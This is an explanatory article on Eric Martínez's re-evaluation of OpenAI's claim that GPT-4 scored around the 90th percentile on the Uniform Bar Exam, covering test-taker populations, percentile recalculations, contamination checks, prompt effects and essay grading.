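# Eric Martínez's re-evaluation of GPT-4's bar exam percentile

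## The bar exam and OpenAI's claim of March 2023

On 14 March 2023 the AI company OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model, and announced that it had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Nearly every US state requires new lawyers to pass the bar exam to get a license. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Eric Martínez (2024) re-ranked the score OpenAI had reported and placed it at about the 68th percentile of July test takers, about the 62nd percentile of first-time test takers, and somewhat below the median of first-time test takers who pass.

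Martínez, a legal scholar at the University of Chicago Law School and the Institute for Law & AI, posted the paper as a preprint in May 2023, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law* published it in March 2024. Martínez accepted that GPT-4 had almost certainly scored high enough for a licence, but disputed its percentile rank and which people it should be ranked against. Martínez also had doubts about the half of the score that came from essays.

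### The Uniform Bar Exam

US states license their own lawyers, but most of them share an exam. The Uniform Bar Exam (UBE) dates from February 2011, and 41 jurisdictions used it in 2023, according to The Bar Examiner's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)*. The Bar Examiner is the magazine of the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the exam. Candidates can transfer their UBE scores between states, and they made 10,054 such transfers in 2023. NCBE is replacing the exam with the NextGen UBE, which some states were to adopt from July 2026. The last sitting of the old exam will be in February 2028, according to The Bar Examiner.

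The exam takes twelve hours over two days and has three components. The Multistate Bar Examination (MBE) consists of 200 multiple-choice questions in six hours and is worth 200 points. The Multistate Essay Examination (MEE) consists of six half-hour essay questions on areas of law that candidates must know beforehand, and is worth 120 points. The Multistate Performance Test (MPT) consists of two 90-minute exercises in practical lawyering, such as drafting a legal memo, and is worth 80 points. NCBE supplies all the law that candidates need for the MPT. The MEE and MPT together form the essay portion, which is worth 200 of the 400 points, the same as the MBE.

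These points are scaled scores, which NCBE calculates from raw marks so that results from harder and easier sittings can be compared. NCBE scores the MBE, and the states grade the written answers. According to The Bar Examiner's *What Is the UBE?*, NCBE then scales the written grades to the MBE so that both halves of the exam have about the same average and spread. A candidate's written score therefore depends both on the grades their essays receive and on how those essays compare with other candidates' essays.

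Each state sets its own passing score. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) lists passing scores from 260, in states such as Alabama and Minnesota, to 273 in Arizona. New York and Illinois required 266, and the most common passing score was 270. States generally set no minimum for any one component, so a candidate's strong multiple-choice answers can make up for weaker essays.

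Candidates can sit the exam in late February or late July. Most July candidates are taking it for the first time, while many February candidates are retaking it after failing in July. Across all US bar exams in 2023, repeat takers made up 22% of July candidates and 61% of February candidates, according to The Bar Examiner's *2023 Statistics Snapshot* (2024). The average UBE score that year was 281.8 in July and 260.9 in February.

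That gap matters when anyone converts a score into a percentile, which is the share of a stated group who score below it. If ten people sit an exam in July and six score below 290, a score of 290 is at the 60th percentile of that group. If ten other people sit in February, most of them after failing once, and nine score below 290, the same score is at the 90th percentile. On the real UBE in 2023, a 270 was above about 62% of February candidates but only about 34% of July candidates, based on adding up the score bands printed in The Bar Examiner.

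### The simulated exam

OpenAI took its bar exam result from four outside researchers. Daniel Martin Katz, a law professor at the Chicago-Kent College of Law, and Michael Bommarito had tested an earlier OpenAI model on the MBE in late 2022. That model did not pass, and they predicted that one could pass within 18 months. They worked with Pablo Arredondo and Shang Gao of Casetext, a legal technology company, to test GPT-4.

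Casetext had a commercial interest in the outcome. It had recently launched an AI legal assistant, CoCounsel, and confirmed when GPT-4 came out that the product ran on it, as LawNext (2023) reported. Arredondo, a Casetext co-founder, said the model heralded "nothing short of a new age in the practice of law". But the four researchers put GPT-4's written answers and their own grades online, and Martínez called their paper "very well-documented and transparent" about how they computed the scores.

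For the multiple-choice half, the researchers used a full-length practice exam of official questions, the first that NCBE had designed to mimic a complete MBE. The written questions were the six essays and two tasks from the real exam of July 2022. The essays covered evidence, contracts, corporations, trusts, civil procedure and real property; the tasks were memos, one on a family law problem and one on criminal law and legal ethics. OpenAI checked whether any of the questions had leaked into GPT-4's training data and found that none had. The July 2022 exam also took place after September 2021, when most of that data ends. On the MBE, the researchers ran the model three times for each combination of prompt and settings and averaged the results. Two of the researchers graded the essays.

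GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the MBE questions correctly, against an average of about 68% for recent candidates. An early version of ChatGPT, which then ran on the older GPT-3.5, managed 49.2%, and pure guessing would yield 25%. GPT-4's best subjects were contracts (88.1%, where students average 70%) and evidence (85.2%, against 65%). It did worse than students in constitutional law and torts. On the written components its answers averaged 4.2 out of 6, for essays and tasks alike, and most states treat a 4 as a passing grade. Katz and colleagues turned these results into UBE points:

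| Component | Points available | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBE (multiple choice) | 200 | 157 | 116 |
| MEE (essays) | 120 | 84 | 60 |
| MPT (practical tasks) | 80 | 56 | 37 |
| Total | 400 | 297 | 213 |

GPT-4's written points match a straight proportion, since 4.2 out of 6 is 70%, and 70% of the 120 and 80 points available is 84 and 56. In a real sitting, NCBE would have scaled the grades, so the 140 points for the essay portion are less certain than the 157 for the MBE. The pass hardly depends on the exact written score, because with 157 points from multiple choice, GPT-4 needed only 116 of the 200 written points to reach even Arizona's passing score of 273.

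OpenAI reported the total as 298. The extra point is in the multiple-choice half, which Martínez gives as 158, and it does not affect the dispute.

### The announcement

In the opening paragraph of its GPT-4 launch post, OpenAI gave the bar exam as its only example of "human-level performance" on professional and academic tests. It said GPT-4's score was "around the top 10% of test takers" and GPT-3.5's was around the bottom 10%. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists scores of 298 out of 400 for GPT-4 ("~90th" percentile) and 213 for GPT-3.5 ("~10th").

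OpenAI hedged the claim more in some places than in others. It wrote "around the top 10%" in the report's abstract but "in the top 10%" in the main text. The product page, OpenAI's *GPT-4* (2023), listed "90th" and "10th" without qualifiers, though a line above them referred to "approximate percentiles". OpenAI did not say which test takers it was comparing GPT-4 with, or give a source for the bar exam percentile.

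In the caption to a chart of all the exam results, OpenAI wrote: "To be conservative we report the lower end of the range of percentiles." This makes sense for the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which US high-school students take for college credit and which have only five grades. GPT-4 got the top grade in AP Biology, as 15% of students do, so its rank could be anywhere from the 85th percentile upwards, and OpenAI plotted 85. The bar exam has no such wide bands, and OpenAI's table gives a single number for it rather than a range. Martínez took the remark to cover the bar result too, which is a natural reading, since OpenAI made no exception for it.

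A careful reader could find grounds for doubt in the rest of the table. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the bar exam result rose by 80 percentile points, more than the result on any other exam OpenAI listed. A selection, using the version of GPT-4 that could also process images:

| Exam | GPT-3.5 percentile | GPT-4 percentile | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 10 | 90 | 80 |
| USA Biology Olympiad semifinal | 31–33 | 99–100 | about 68 |
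| GRE Quantitative | 25 | 80 | 55 |
| LSAT | 40 | 88 | 48 |
| GRE Verbal | 63 | 99 | 36 |
| GRE Writing | 54 | 54 | 0 |
| AP English Language | 14–44 | 14–44 | 0 |
| AP English Literature | 8–22 | 8–22 | 0 |

The GRE is a general admission test for graduate school, and the LSAT is the admission test for law school, so the LSAT is the test on the list most closely related to the bar exam. Martínez gives the LSAT rise as 40 points, which matches neither version of GPT-4 that OpenAI tested. The version with image input rose by 48 points, and the version without it rose by 43, to the 83rd percentile. Martínez's figure of 36 points for GRE Verbal is for the version with image input, so the consistent figure for the LSAT is 48. The error has little effect on the argument, because 48 is still far below the 80-point rise on the bar exam. However, Martínez's statement that the bar exam rise "far exceeded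 that of any other test" is a little strong, given the 68-point rise on the biology olympiad.

The writing exams are harder to square with the bar result. GPT-4 ranked no higher than GPT-3.5 on GRE Writing or either of the AP English exams. Yet about half of its gain on the bar exam came from writing. By Katz and colleagues' scores, GPT-4 beat ChatGPT by 41 points on the MBE and 43 on the essay portion. There are innocent explanations. An AP grade of 2 covers a wide range of essays, so some progress may have gone unrecorded. Bar exam essays also mostly test whether the writer knows the right rule and can apply it to the facts, which the AP English exams do not test. The mismatch justifies only a closer look at how the bar essays were graded.

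Fortune (2023) noticed the poor AP English results the day after the launch, and reported that some machine learning experts already suspected the exam scores were less impressive than they looked. Much of the coverage simply repeated the percentile. The ABA Journal, the magazine of the American Bar Association, ran the headline *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. A post on JD Supra, a site for legal commentary, left out "nearing" and stated that GPT-4 had "scored in the 90th percentile". Katz's own university, Illinois Tech, made a larger error. Its article *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* gave 75% as the model's score "on the bar exam", good enough for the 90th percentile, although 75% was the result on the multiple-choice half alone.

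Headlines also changed the comparison group. OpenAI had compared GPT-4 with test takers. Among the headlines Martínez lists, TaxProf Blog reported that GPT-4 beat 90% of "aspiring lawyers", and Forbes reported that it beat 90% of "lawyers trying to pass the bar", though most people taking the exam are not yet lawyers. In 2023, 34% of July candidates and 60% of February candidates failed, according to The Bar Examiner.

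## Martínez's recalculation of the percentile

### The source of the 90th percentile

In the appendix to its technical report, OpenAI explained where it got most of the percentiles in its results table. It used "the most recently available score distributions" and cited sources for the SAT (a college admission test), the GRE, the AP exams, and the biology and mathematics contests. It gave no source for the bar exam or LSAT percentiles. For the UBE, the appendix records only who ran the test.

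Martínez checked these citations, then looked elsewhere for the number. NCBE was an unlikely source because it published no UBE percentiles at the time, and the states generally publish only pass rates. That left the draft paper by Katz and colleagues, who had given GPT-4 the exam. They were mainly interested in whether it passed, and ranked its total score against people's only in a footnote. Using "a percentile chart from a recent exam administration", they put ChatGPT below the 10th percentile and GPT-4 "approaching the 90th percentile". They did not name the chart, but wrote that such charts were generally available online.

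The best-known charts online came from Illinois. Illinois did not adopt the UBE until July 2019, but its own exam was similar, and before the switch its Board of Admissions to the Bar published charts that turned scores into percentiles. Candidates in other states used them as a rough guide. Martínez compared the chart for February 2019 with the chart for July 2018:

| UBE score | February percentile | July percentile |
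|---|---|---|
| 320 | 98 | 90 |
| 300 | 90 | 70 |
| 290 | 85 | 59 |
| 280 | 73 | 48 |
| 270 | 58 | 37 |
| 260 | 44 | 27 |
| 220 | 5 | 2 |

GPT-4's 298 comes out at about the 89th percentile in February and the 68th in July.

Martínez inferred that OpenAI relied on a February chart. Neither OpenAI nor Katz and colleagues named one. Martínez thanked Katz for comments on the preprint but reported no confirmation from Katz or OpenAI.

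The inference is still a good one. The February figure matches the claim, and the July figure is far from it. February 2019 was also the last sitting before Illinois changed exams, which would make its chart the "most recently available". And anyone who searched the web for UBE percentiles was likely to find February numbers without a clear label. *UBE Percentiles*, a page from the bar exam tutoring company JD Advising, put a 260 at the 44th percentile of UBE takers, which is the February figure, but did not mention the month. JD Advising's *How to Interpret Your Bar Exam Score Report* dated its list to February 2019, with 300 at about the 90th percentile, but added that the numbers do not change significantly from one sitting to the next. A third JD Advising page, *Understanding Your UBE Results*, said the percentile for a 330 was "probably a little lower for a July exam". The July figure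 is a little lower at 330, 96 instead of 99, but at 300 it is 20 points lower.

The percentile for GPT-3.5 fits the February chart less well. Its score of 213 falls near the 2nd percentile on that chart, but OpenAI reported "~10th", which is closer to the footnote's description of ChatGPT as "below the 10th percentile". Perhaps OpenAI took both numbers from its collaborators and rounded "below the 10th" and "approaching the 90th" to 10 and 90. The February chart would then be the indirect source.

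### Who takes the exam in February

The two charts differ because so many February candidates are retaking the exam. Among Illinois candidates in February 2021, Martínez counted 426 repeat takers and 284 first-time takers, so 60% had taken the exam before. The national share was higher around the time of the charts. NCBE's *Average Scores on Multistate Bar Exam Return to February 2020 Levels* reports that 67% of those who took the MBE in February 2018 were repeat takers.

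To show how much weaker the February group is, Martínez cited median scores of about 264 in February and 282 in July, and Illinois pass rates of 43% and 68%. (The Bar Examiner reports the same two pass rates for the whole country in 2024.) These figures compare the two sittings, though Martínez offered the medians as evidence about repeat takers. A footnote compares repeat and first-time takers more directly. In Illinois in February 2023, 62% of first-time takers passed, compared with 35% of repeat takers. Nationally, repeat takers in July score about 16 points below first-time takers on the MBE alone.

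A tutor had noticed the same gap years before GPT-4. MBE Tutorial's *February 2019 MBE Percentiles* (2019) reports that an MBE score of 140 was at the 49th percentile in Illinois in July 2018 and at the 73rd in February 2019.

Illinois's July candidates seem typical of July candidates nationally. GPT-4's multiple-choice score of 158 falls at about the 84th percentile on the national July 2022 distribution in NCBE's *The Multistate Bar Examination (MBE)*, and at the 86th on the Illinois July chart.

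### The estimate for first-time takers

Repeat takers sit the exam in July too, so even the July chart overstates GPT-4's rank relative to people fresh from law school. Martínez therefore estimated its rank among first-time takers alone, which also avoids counting people twice when they fail and retake the exam. NCBE does not publish the distribution of first-time scores, so Martínez had to construct one. He assumed that scores follow a normal, or bell-shaped, curve. Such a curve depends only on the mean and the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the mean.

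Martínez took the mean MBE score for first-time takers, 143.8, from NCBE's magazine. Because NCBE scales the written half of the exam to the MBE, he used 143.8 for that half too, which gave a mean total score of 287.6.

For the standard deviation of the total, Martínez worked backwards from New York, the state with the most candidates. If the mean is known, and so is the share of people below one particular score, the formula for the spread is:

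σ = (x − μ) / z

Here x is the passing score, μ is the mean, and z is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which the share of scores that fail lies. New York's passing score is 266, 21.6 points below the mean. Martínez did not give the pass rate, but the percentiles in the paper imply a standard deviation of about 35, and therefore a failure rate of about 27%. The z for 27% is about −0.62, and −21.6 divided by −0.62 is about 35.

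GPT-4's 298 is 10.4 points above the mean, or 0.3 standard deviations, and 62% of a normal curve lies below that point.

To rank GPT-4 against passers, Martínez removed every score below 270, the most common passing score. About 31% of the curve lies below 270, which leaves 69%. GPT-4 beats 62 − 31 = 31 of those 69 points, or 45% of passers. For the two halves of the exam, Martínez took the standard deviation from NCBE's distribution of July MBE scores and removed everything below 135, half of 270. The results were:

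| Comparison group | Total (298) | MBE (158) | Essays (140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July takers (Illinois chart) | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Passers | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-3.5 also drops, to about the 2nd percentile of first-time takers. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is then about 60 percentile points instead of 80, less than the improvement on the biology olympiad.

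The paper's abstract and discussion put GPT-4 at about the 48th percentile of passers, but its results section and main table put it at the 45th. In the paper's longer conversion table, the 48th percentile corresponds to a score of 300. The 48th percentile figure is probably left over from an earlier version. The preprint's abstract put GPT-4 at the 63rd percentile of first-time takers and the 48th of passers, and that version estimated the spread of scores from Illinois data instead of New York's pass rate. A standard deviation of about 31 produces those percentiles, while 35 produces the 62nd and 45th. The 45th percentile is the correct figure for the published paper's method.

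### How much depends on the assumptions

The sums that follow are not Martínez's. They test how far the results would move under other assumptions.

A standard deviation of 35 is too high for the total of the two halves that Martínez added together. If each half has standard deviation s and the correlation between them is r, the total has standard deviation s × √(2(1 + r)). NCBE reports a standard deviation of 17.0 for the July 2022 MBE, and its *July 2018 MBE* lists values between 16.0 and 16.8 for the five years to 2018. Even if every candidate did equally well on both halves (r = 1), a standard deviation of 17 on each half would give a total standard deviation of only 34.

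Real candidates are less consistent than that. NCBE's statistics do not include the correlation between the two halves of the exam, but the Colorado Board of Law Examiners' *July 2024 Examination Statistics* allow an estimate. In Colorado, the standard deviation is 14.7 on the MBE and 27.3 on the total, and the two halves have almost the same average. If they also have the same spread, their correlation is about 0.74. With that correlation and a spread of 17.0 on each half, the national total would have a standard deviation of about 32. The Bar Examiner gives 32.1 for all July 2024 candidates, but 34.2 for July 2025.

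The lower spread moves GPT-4 from the 62nd to the 63rd percentile of first-time takers, and from the 45th to about the 48th percentile of passers. The preprint's figures were therefore at least as good as the ones that replaced them.

Martínez's estimate of the standard deviation is high, probably because he combined a national mean with New York's pass rate, and the formula is very sensitive to a mismatch between the two. The same pass rate would imply a standard deviation of 27 if New York's first-time takers averaged 5 points less than the national group, and 43 if they averaged 5 points more. GPT-4's rank among first-time takers would still only range from the 65th percentile to the 60th, because its score of 298 is so close to the mean that the standard deviation hardly matters. Its rank among passers would vary more, from the 53rd percentile to the 39th.

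The 15th percentile on essays has a separate problem, because Martínez removed every essay score below 135 as if all passers had to reach that score, and the exam has no such rule. A candidate with 145 on the MBE and 130 on the essays passes with 275 but is missing from his comparison. Martínez called the assumption "implausible" in a footnote, and argued that an error on one half would be offset by an opposite error on the other. That does not seem to happen, since both ranks rise when the comparison keeps everyone whose total reaches 270, with the correlation of 0.74 and the spread of 17.0. GPT-4's essay rank rises to about the 19th percentile of passers, which is still poor, and its MBE rank rises to about the 72nd. Part of the change comes from the smaller spread.

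### A check against real UBE scores

NCBE has since started to publish the distribution of UBE scores, which makes much of this estimation unnecessary. The 2023 figures in The Bar Examiner use data as of 31 January 2024, one day after the journal accepted Martínez's paper. The scores come in bands of ten points, so the percentiles below assume that candidates are spread evenly within each band. They show where a 298 would have ranked:

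| Comparison group | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | 90th | 89th | 90th |
| July takers | 66th | 62nd | 60th |
| All takers in the year | 73rd | 69th | 68th |
| July takers scoring 270 or more | 49th | 45th | 43rd |
| All takers scoring 270 or more | 53rd | 50th | 48th |

The February row supports OpenAI's statement. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, the latest sitting had been about three weeks earlier, and a score of 298 would have been around the top 10% of the people who took it. But the statement was wrong about July candidates, who outnumbered February candidates by more than two to one that year.

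The July row supports Martínez. The old Illinois chart put GPT-4's score at the 68th percentile, and the actual July 2023 distribution puts it at the 66th. By July 2024 the score had slipped to the 62nd percentile of all takers because candidates had done better. According to NCBE (2024), the average MBE score that month was the highest for any July since 2013, leaving aside the disrupted sittings of 2020. GPT-4 would have ranked below the 62nd percentile among first-time takers.

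### Choosing a comparison group

OpenAI's "test takers" most naturally means everyone who takes the exam. Among all takers in 2023, GPT-4's score falls at about the 73rd percentile, which is higher than any of Martínez's own estimates but well below the 90th. First-time takers are the better group for comparing GPT-4 with new law graduates, because the score of someone who has failed twice is weak evidence of what a legal education normally produces.

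If the claim is about lawyers, as it was in some of the headlines, the right comparison group is people who passed. Martínez called this group "qualified attorneys", but it leaves out many lawyers who passed on the second attempt or scored below 270 in states with a lower passing score. The last row of the table above includes successful repeat takers from both sittings, and GPT-4 ranks almost exactly in the middle of that group. Counting the lawyers who passed with less than 270 would raise its rank a little. "About average for someone who passes" is therefore a safer description than "below average".

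Martínez also doubted that any rank above the passing score means much. A candidate who gets 271 receives the same license as one who gets 340, whereas a higher LSAT score can get an applicant into a better law school. Many people presumably stop studying once they feel safe. Their scores would partly reflect how much margin they wanted, and GPT-4 would look better against them than against people all trying for the top mark. This objection applies equally to the 90th percentile and the 45th, though it has limits, because nobody can aim precisely at 270 and a nervous candidate has good reason to overshoot.

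Martínez put the most weight on the essays, which are closer to a lawyer's daily work than multiple-choice questions are, and concluded that most lawyers write better essays than GPT-4. That conclusion would still hold if GPT-4 were at the 19th percentile of passers instead of the 15th, provided that its essays deserved 140 points.

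## The check on the score itself

Every percentile so far is based on GPT-4's reported score of 298, and Martínez also checked whether that score was right. He reran GPT-4 on the multiple-choice half of the exam and got the same result. He found several weaknesses in how Katz and colleagues had graded the essays, but he did not regrade them.

### Repeating the multiple-choice test

A language model generates text one word, or part of a word, at a time. A setting called temperature controls how random each choice of word is. At 0 the model nearly always picks the most likely word, and at higher settings its answers vary more. Katz and colleagues had run GPT-4 on the MBE at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, with two prompts. In both prompts they told the model to answer as if taking the bar exam and to rank its three best choices, and in one they also asked for a justification with legal authority.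 They ran each combination of temperature and prompt three times, for 18 runs in total.

Martínez bought the official practice questions, kept both original prompts, added temperatures of 0.25 and 0.7, and ran each combination five times, for a total of 50 runs. GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 75.7% in the original test. The ten combinations all averaged between 75.0% and 76.6%, and neither the temperature nor the choice between these two prompts had a statistically significant effect. He converted the result to a scaled score using a chart from JD Advising and confirmed the reported score of 158.

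The replication also answers a later criticism. GPT-4's 75.7% on the MBE was the average of all the runs, so Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025) were wrong about the MBE when they wrote, in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, that Katz's team had presented only GPT-4's best performances.

Martínez's 95% confidence interval of 74.7% to 76.4% overstates the precision of the result. It is about what one gets by treating all 10,000 answers as independent, but GPT-4 was answering the same 200 questions fifty times. With a fresh set of 200 questions, luck alone could move its result by up to about 6 percentage points either way, or roughly ten scaled points. Human candidates face similar luck, so this is no special reason to distrust GPT-4's score, but a difference of two or three points doesn't mean much.

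### Whether GPT-4 had seen the questions

The evidence on whether the exam questions were in GPT-4's training data comes from OpenAI's own contamination check, since asking the same questions again cannot show this. OpenAI removed the spaces and symbols from the questions and the training data, then searched the data for three random 50-character strings from each question. It counted a question as contaminated if any of the three matched. OpenAI reported 0% contamination for the bar exam, compared with 39% for the LSAT and 100% for GRE Writing.

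OpenAI acknowledged that this method can miss a question if the copy in the training data differs slightly, and can produce false matches. The search covered the questions but not the answers. OpenAI also did not explicitly check the much smaller set of data it used to train the model on human feedback, though it thought that data was unlikely to contain the questions. Fernandes and colleagues add that nobody outside the company can verify the result.

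The essay questions are newer than most of the training data, but the multiple-choice questions come from earlier sittings of the exam, and NCBE announced the practice test in 2021, so they could have been in the training data. Still, there is no sign that this raised the score. On the LSAT, where OpenAI did find questions that matched the training data, GPT-4 got 84% of the clean questions right and 64% of the contaminated ones.

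Martínez's own, broader complaint was that people sit the bar exam without books, while a model trained on a vast amount of text in effect takes it "open-book". That affects what the score implies about GPT-4 as a lawyer, but not whether the score is accurate.

### The effect of the prompt

The two original prompts were much alike, so Martínez tested two that differed more. In one condition, he gave GPT-4 only the instruction "Please answer the following question", the question and the choices. In the other, he used the best settings from the replication and added several sample MBE questions with answers and explanations. He ran each condition five times at a temperature of 0.5. GPT-4 got 70.9% right with the bare prompt and 79.5% with the sample questions, a statistically significant difference.

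The table shows how much this changes GPT-4's percentile among first-time takers. The last two columns, which are not in the paper, add 140 points for the essays and apply Martínez's method to the total.

| Prompt | Correct | MBE score | MBE percentile | Total | Total percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 70.9% | 150 | 64th | 290 | 53rd |
| Original prompts | 75.6% | 158 | 79th | 298 | 62nd |
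| With worked examples | 79.5% | 164 | 87th | 304 | 68th |

The worked examples explain only part of the gap. The two conditions also differed in layout and in whether the prompt identified the test as a bar exam. The best settings in the replication reached 76.6% without examples, so the examples probably added about 3 percentage points and the other changes nearly 6.

A single figure such as 298 therefore describes GPT-4 together with a particular prompt. The fairest prompt depends on what the score is used to judge. Someone who types in a legal problem without preparation will get results closer to the bare condition. For a comparison with candidates, who study sample questions before the exam, worked examples seem reasonable. OpenAI used them for the multiple-choice sections of the other exams in its table, while Katz and colleagues gave GPT-4 none, which if anything put it at a disadvantage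 on the bar exam. They expected better prompting to raise scores, and it did on the MBE.

### How bar examiners grade essays

The essay portion is harder to check because its score depends on graders' judgment. In *13 Best Practices for Grading Essays and Performance Tests*, Olson (2019) describes how NCBE prepares the states' graders. For each essay question, NCBE gives them a detailed analysis of the legal issues and a page or two of grading guidelines, which draw on at least 30 real answers from that sitting. For each practical task, it gives them a point sheet with the issues and the intended analysis. It also holds a grading workshop on the Saturday after the exam.

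Graders should then read at least 30 answers from their own state before they start grading. They calibrate by stopping after every five or so to compare grades and settle their differences. Some of these answers reappear later in the pile with the agreed grade hidden, so that graders can see whether their standards have drifted. Examiners replace names with codes so that graders do not know whose work they are reading, according to The Bar Examiner's *Regrading Essays and MPTs*. In Colorado, every member of a grading team grades the same test answers at regular intervals. If their grades differ, they discuss why and review the essays they have just graded, according to the Colorado Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel.

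The grades are relative. Gundersen (2016) explains in *It's All Relative* that the best answers in the pile get a 6 even if none of them covers every point, and the weakest get a 1 even if they have some merit. A raw total has no fixed meaning until NCBE scales it to the MBE scores of the same state's candidates.

Martínez wrote that the official protocol "mandates" trained graders, which makes the system sound more uniform than it is. Olson was recommending good practice to states that run their own grading, and Gundersen reports that most but not all of those states take part in the workshop. But even in small states, graders have many real answers to the same question to compare.

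### How the researchers graded GPT-4's essays

Katz and colleagues had no such pile of answers. Two of them, a tenured law professor and a lawyer licensed in several states, read GPT-4's answers and agreed on a grade for each. They compared the answers with Maryland's "representative good answers", which candidates wrote in July 2022. Maryland's examiners describe these as successful answers by people who passed, neither average nor necessarily perfect. The examiners do not give the scores, so an answer that looks as good as one of these could deserve any of a range of grades.

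Martínez objected that the two graders did not report using a scoring guide or having any training in bar exam grading, and that they knew they were reading GPT-4's work. The graders did ask other lawyers for a second opinion, and those lawyers gave grades that "met or exceeded" their own. These lawyers saw "blinded samples" according to the draft that Martínez quotes, but "selected samples" according to the published version. Neither phrase specifies how many answers they saw, and they presumably had no official guide or calibration either.

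GPT-4 also did not take quite the same written exam as the candidates. Each essay question has three or four parts, and the researchers found that GPT-4 gave more detailed answers when it saw one part at a time. So they split up the essay questions, lightly rewording the parts into full sentences, and split up the practical tasks too. Unlike the candidates, GPT-4 did not have to divide half an hour between the parts of an essay.

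In their defence, the researchers acknowledged that they could not reproduce NCBE's process, and said they debated each grade and leaned towards the lower one. They also invited readers to judge the published answers for themselves. Their grades ranged from 5.0 out of 6 for evidence down to 3.5 for civil procedure, and they described GPT-4's worst mistakes, such as a wrong answer on whether a federal court could still hear a case after a new party joined it. Rough grades are enough to support their main claim, which was that GPT-4 had passed.

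The essay grades are not good enough for a percentile. When two graders talk until they agree, their grades don't measure how far independent graders would differ, and the differences can be large. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), which covers essays from the Thai bar exam, three human graders gave the same answer 0, 3 and 4. That was a bad case, and on some other answers all the graders were within a point of each other. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) used law faculty and the score bands from the official grading policy, which are a firmer basis for grading than Maryland's sample answers. But it assigned only one expert to each subject, so it doesn't measure disagreement between graders either.

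For the other writing exams, AP English and GRE Writing, OpenAI used one or two outside contractors who had experience grading those essays. GPT-4 wrote no better than GPT-3.5 on those exams, but it wrote much better on the bar essays, whose graders were less independent. This strengthens the suspicion that the bar essay grades were generous, though the exams also test different things.

Martínez left aside another weak spot, the simple proportion that turned 4.2 out of 6 into 140 points. Under relative grading, Olson expects mostly 3s and 4s, with fewer scores towards either end, so the average should be near 3.5. An average of 4.2 would then be well above the middle, and scaling would lift it above the July average of about 140. If a 4 instead stands for a bare pass, as the researchers assumed, it corresponds to about 135 points, and 4.2 comes out close to 140. The essay score could therefore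 be too low as well as too high.

### Nine points fewer on the essays

To show how much the essay score matters, Martínez supposed that GPT-4 deserved nine points fewer. By simple proportion, nine points is only about a quarter of a grade on the six-point scale. He estimated that this would drop GPT-4 to the 31st percentile of July takers, the 24th of first-time takers, and below the 5th of those who passed.

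Those figures fit the essay portion alone, although his sentence does not say so and the one before it is about the whole exam. With nine points fewer, the essay score falls from 140 to 131 and the total from 298 to 289. The percentiles for the total below come from Martínez's own conversion table:

| Comparison group | Essays: 140 | Essays: 131 | Total: 298 | Total: 289 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July takers | 48th | 31st | 68th | about 58th |
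| First-time takers | 42nd | 24th | 62nd | about 52nd |
| Passers | 15th | below 5th | 45th | about 30th |

GPT-4's total of 289 is still slightly above the middle of first-time takers, so it would be badly misleading to treat the 24th percentile as its overall rank. Among passers, an essay score of 131 necessarily ranks last, because Martínez removed every essay score below 135 from that group. If the group instead includes everyone with a total of at least 270, under the same assumptions as in the earlier recalculation, 131 falls at about the 3rd percentile, so "below 5th" is right for the essays.

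GPT-4 would pass even with a lower score. A total of 289 is enough in every UBE state, and so is 281, GPT-4's total with the bare prompt's 150 on the MBE and 131 on the essays. Even in Arizona, GPT-4's 298 would be a fail only if the graders had been too generous by an average of almost 0.8 of a grade.

GPT-4's rank on the essays is much less certain. Scoring a quarter of a grade lower would move it from the 42nd percentile of first-time takers to the 24th, and scoring a quarter of a grade higher would move it to about the 62nd. Martínez showed that the evidence for 140 points is too weak to support a precise rank. He also suspected that the true score was lower, which is plausible because the questions were split and the graders knew whose work they were reading. But he did not produce a corrected score, and most of his objections are reasons to expect error without indicating whether the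 score is too high or too low. They equally weaken his own finding that GPT-4's essays rank at the 15th percentile of passers, which relies on the same 140 points.

Trained graders could settle much of this by scoring GPT-4's published answers mixed, unlabelled, with real answers from July 2022. No one seems to have published such a regrading. Fernandes and colleagues repeated Martínez's criticisms in 2025 but tested their own models only on the MBE, because expert grading of essays would have taken too much time and money.

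## Responses since 2024 and how AI companies report comparisons with people

### The replies from OpenAI and the researchers

OpenAI's replies to Martínez did not explain the 90th percentile figure. *Can GPT-4 do as well on the bar exam as OpenAI claims?*, in the newsletter Tech Brew, reports that the company declined to comment when the journal article came out. According to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, OpenAI referred the publication to a page in the appendix of the GPT-4 technical report. The relevant line there credits Casetext and CodeX, Stanford's center for legal informatics, with running the exam, which produced the score of 298. It does not identify who converted that score into a percentile or which chart they used.

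OpenAI does not seem to have corrected the claim either. The March 2024 version of its technical report, published about ten months after Martínez's preprint, still lists a score of 298 as "~90th" percentile. In June 2026, OpenAI's product page still said that GPT-4 scored "around the top 10% of test takers", which would have been accurate if limited to February test takers.

Katz and colleagues published the journal version of their paper in April 2024, two weeks after Martínez's. They list his preprint among their references and keep GPT-4's total score of 297. In the main text, they compare GPT-4 with the passing scores and the average candidate, and conclude that it passed "by a significant margin", which Martínez does not dispute. They also advise lawyers to have a person check the output.

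In a 2023 post on JD Supra, Casetext promoted the study as a "deep dive" on GPT-4's score in the 90th percentile, although the researchers had given a percentile for the total score only in a footnote. Casetext disclosed its own interest in the same post.

### Errors in reports of the correction

Journalists and researchers made mistakes when they reported Martínez's findings. Live Science put GPT-4 at the 48th percentile of first-time takers overall and the 15th on essays, but those are Martínez's figures for people who passed. His figures for first-time takers are the 62nd and the 42nd, so Live Science placed GPT-4's overall score just below the middle of that group instead of above it. Live Science also wrote that GPT-4 reached the top 10% only in comparison with repeat takers, which overlooks the first-time takers who sit the exam in February.

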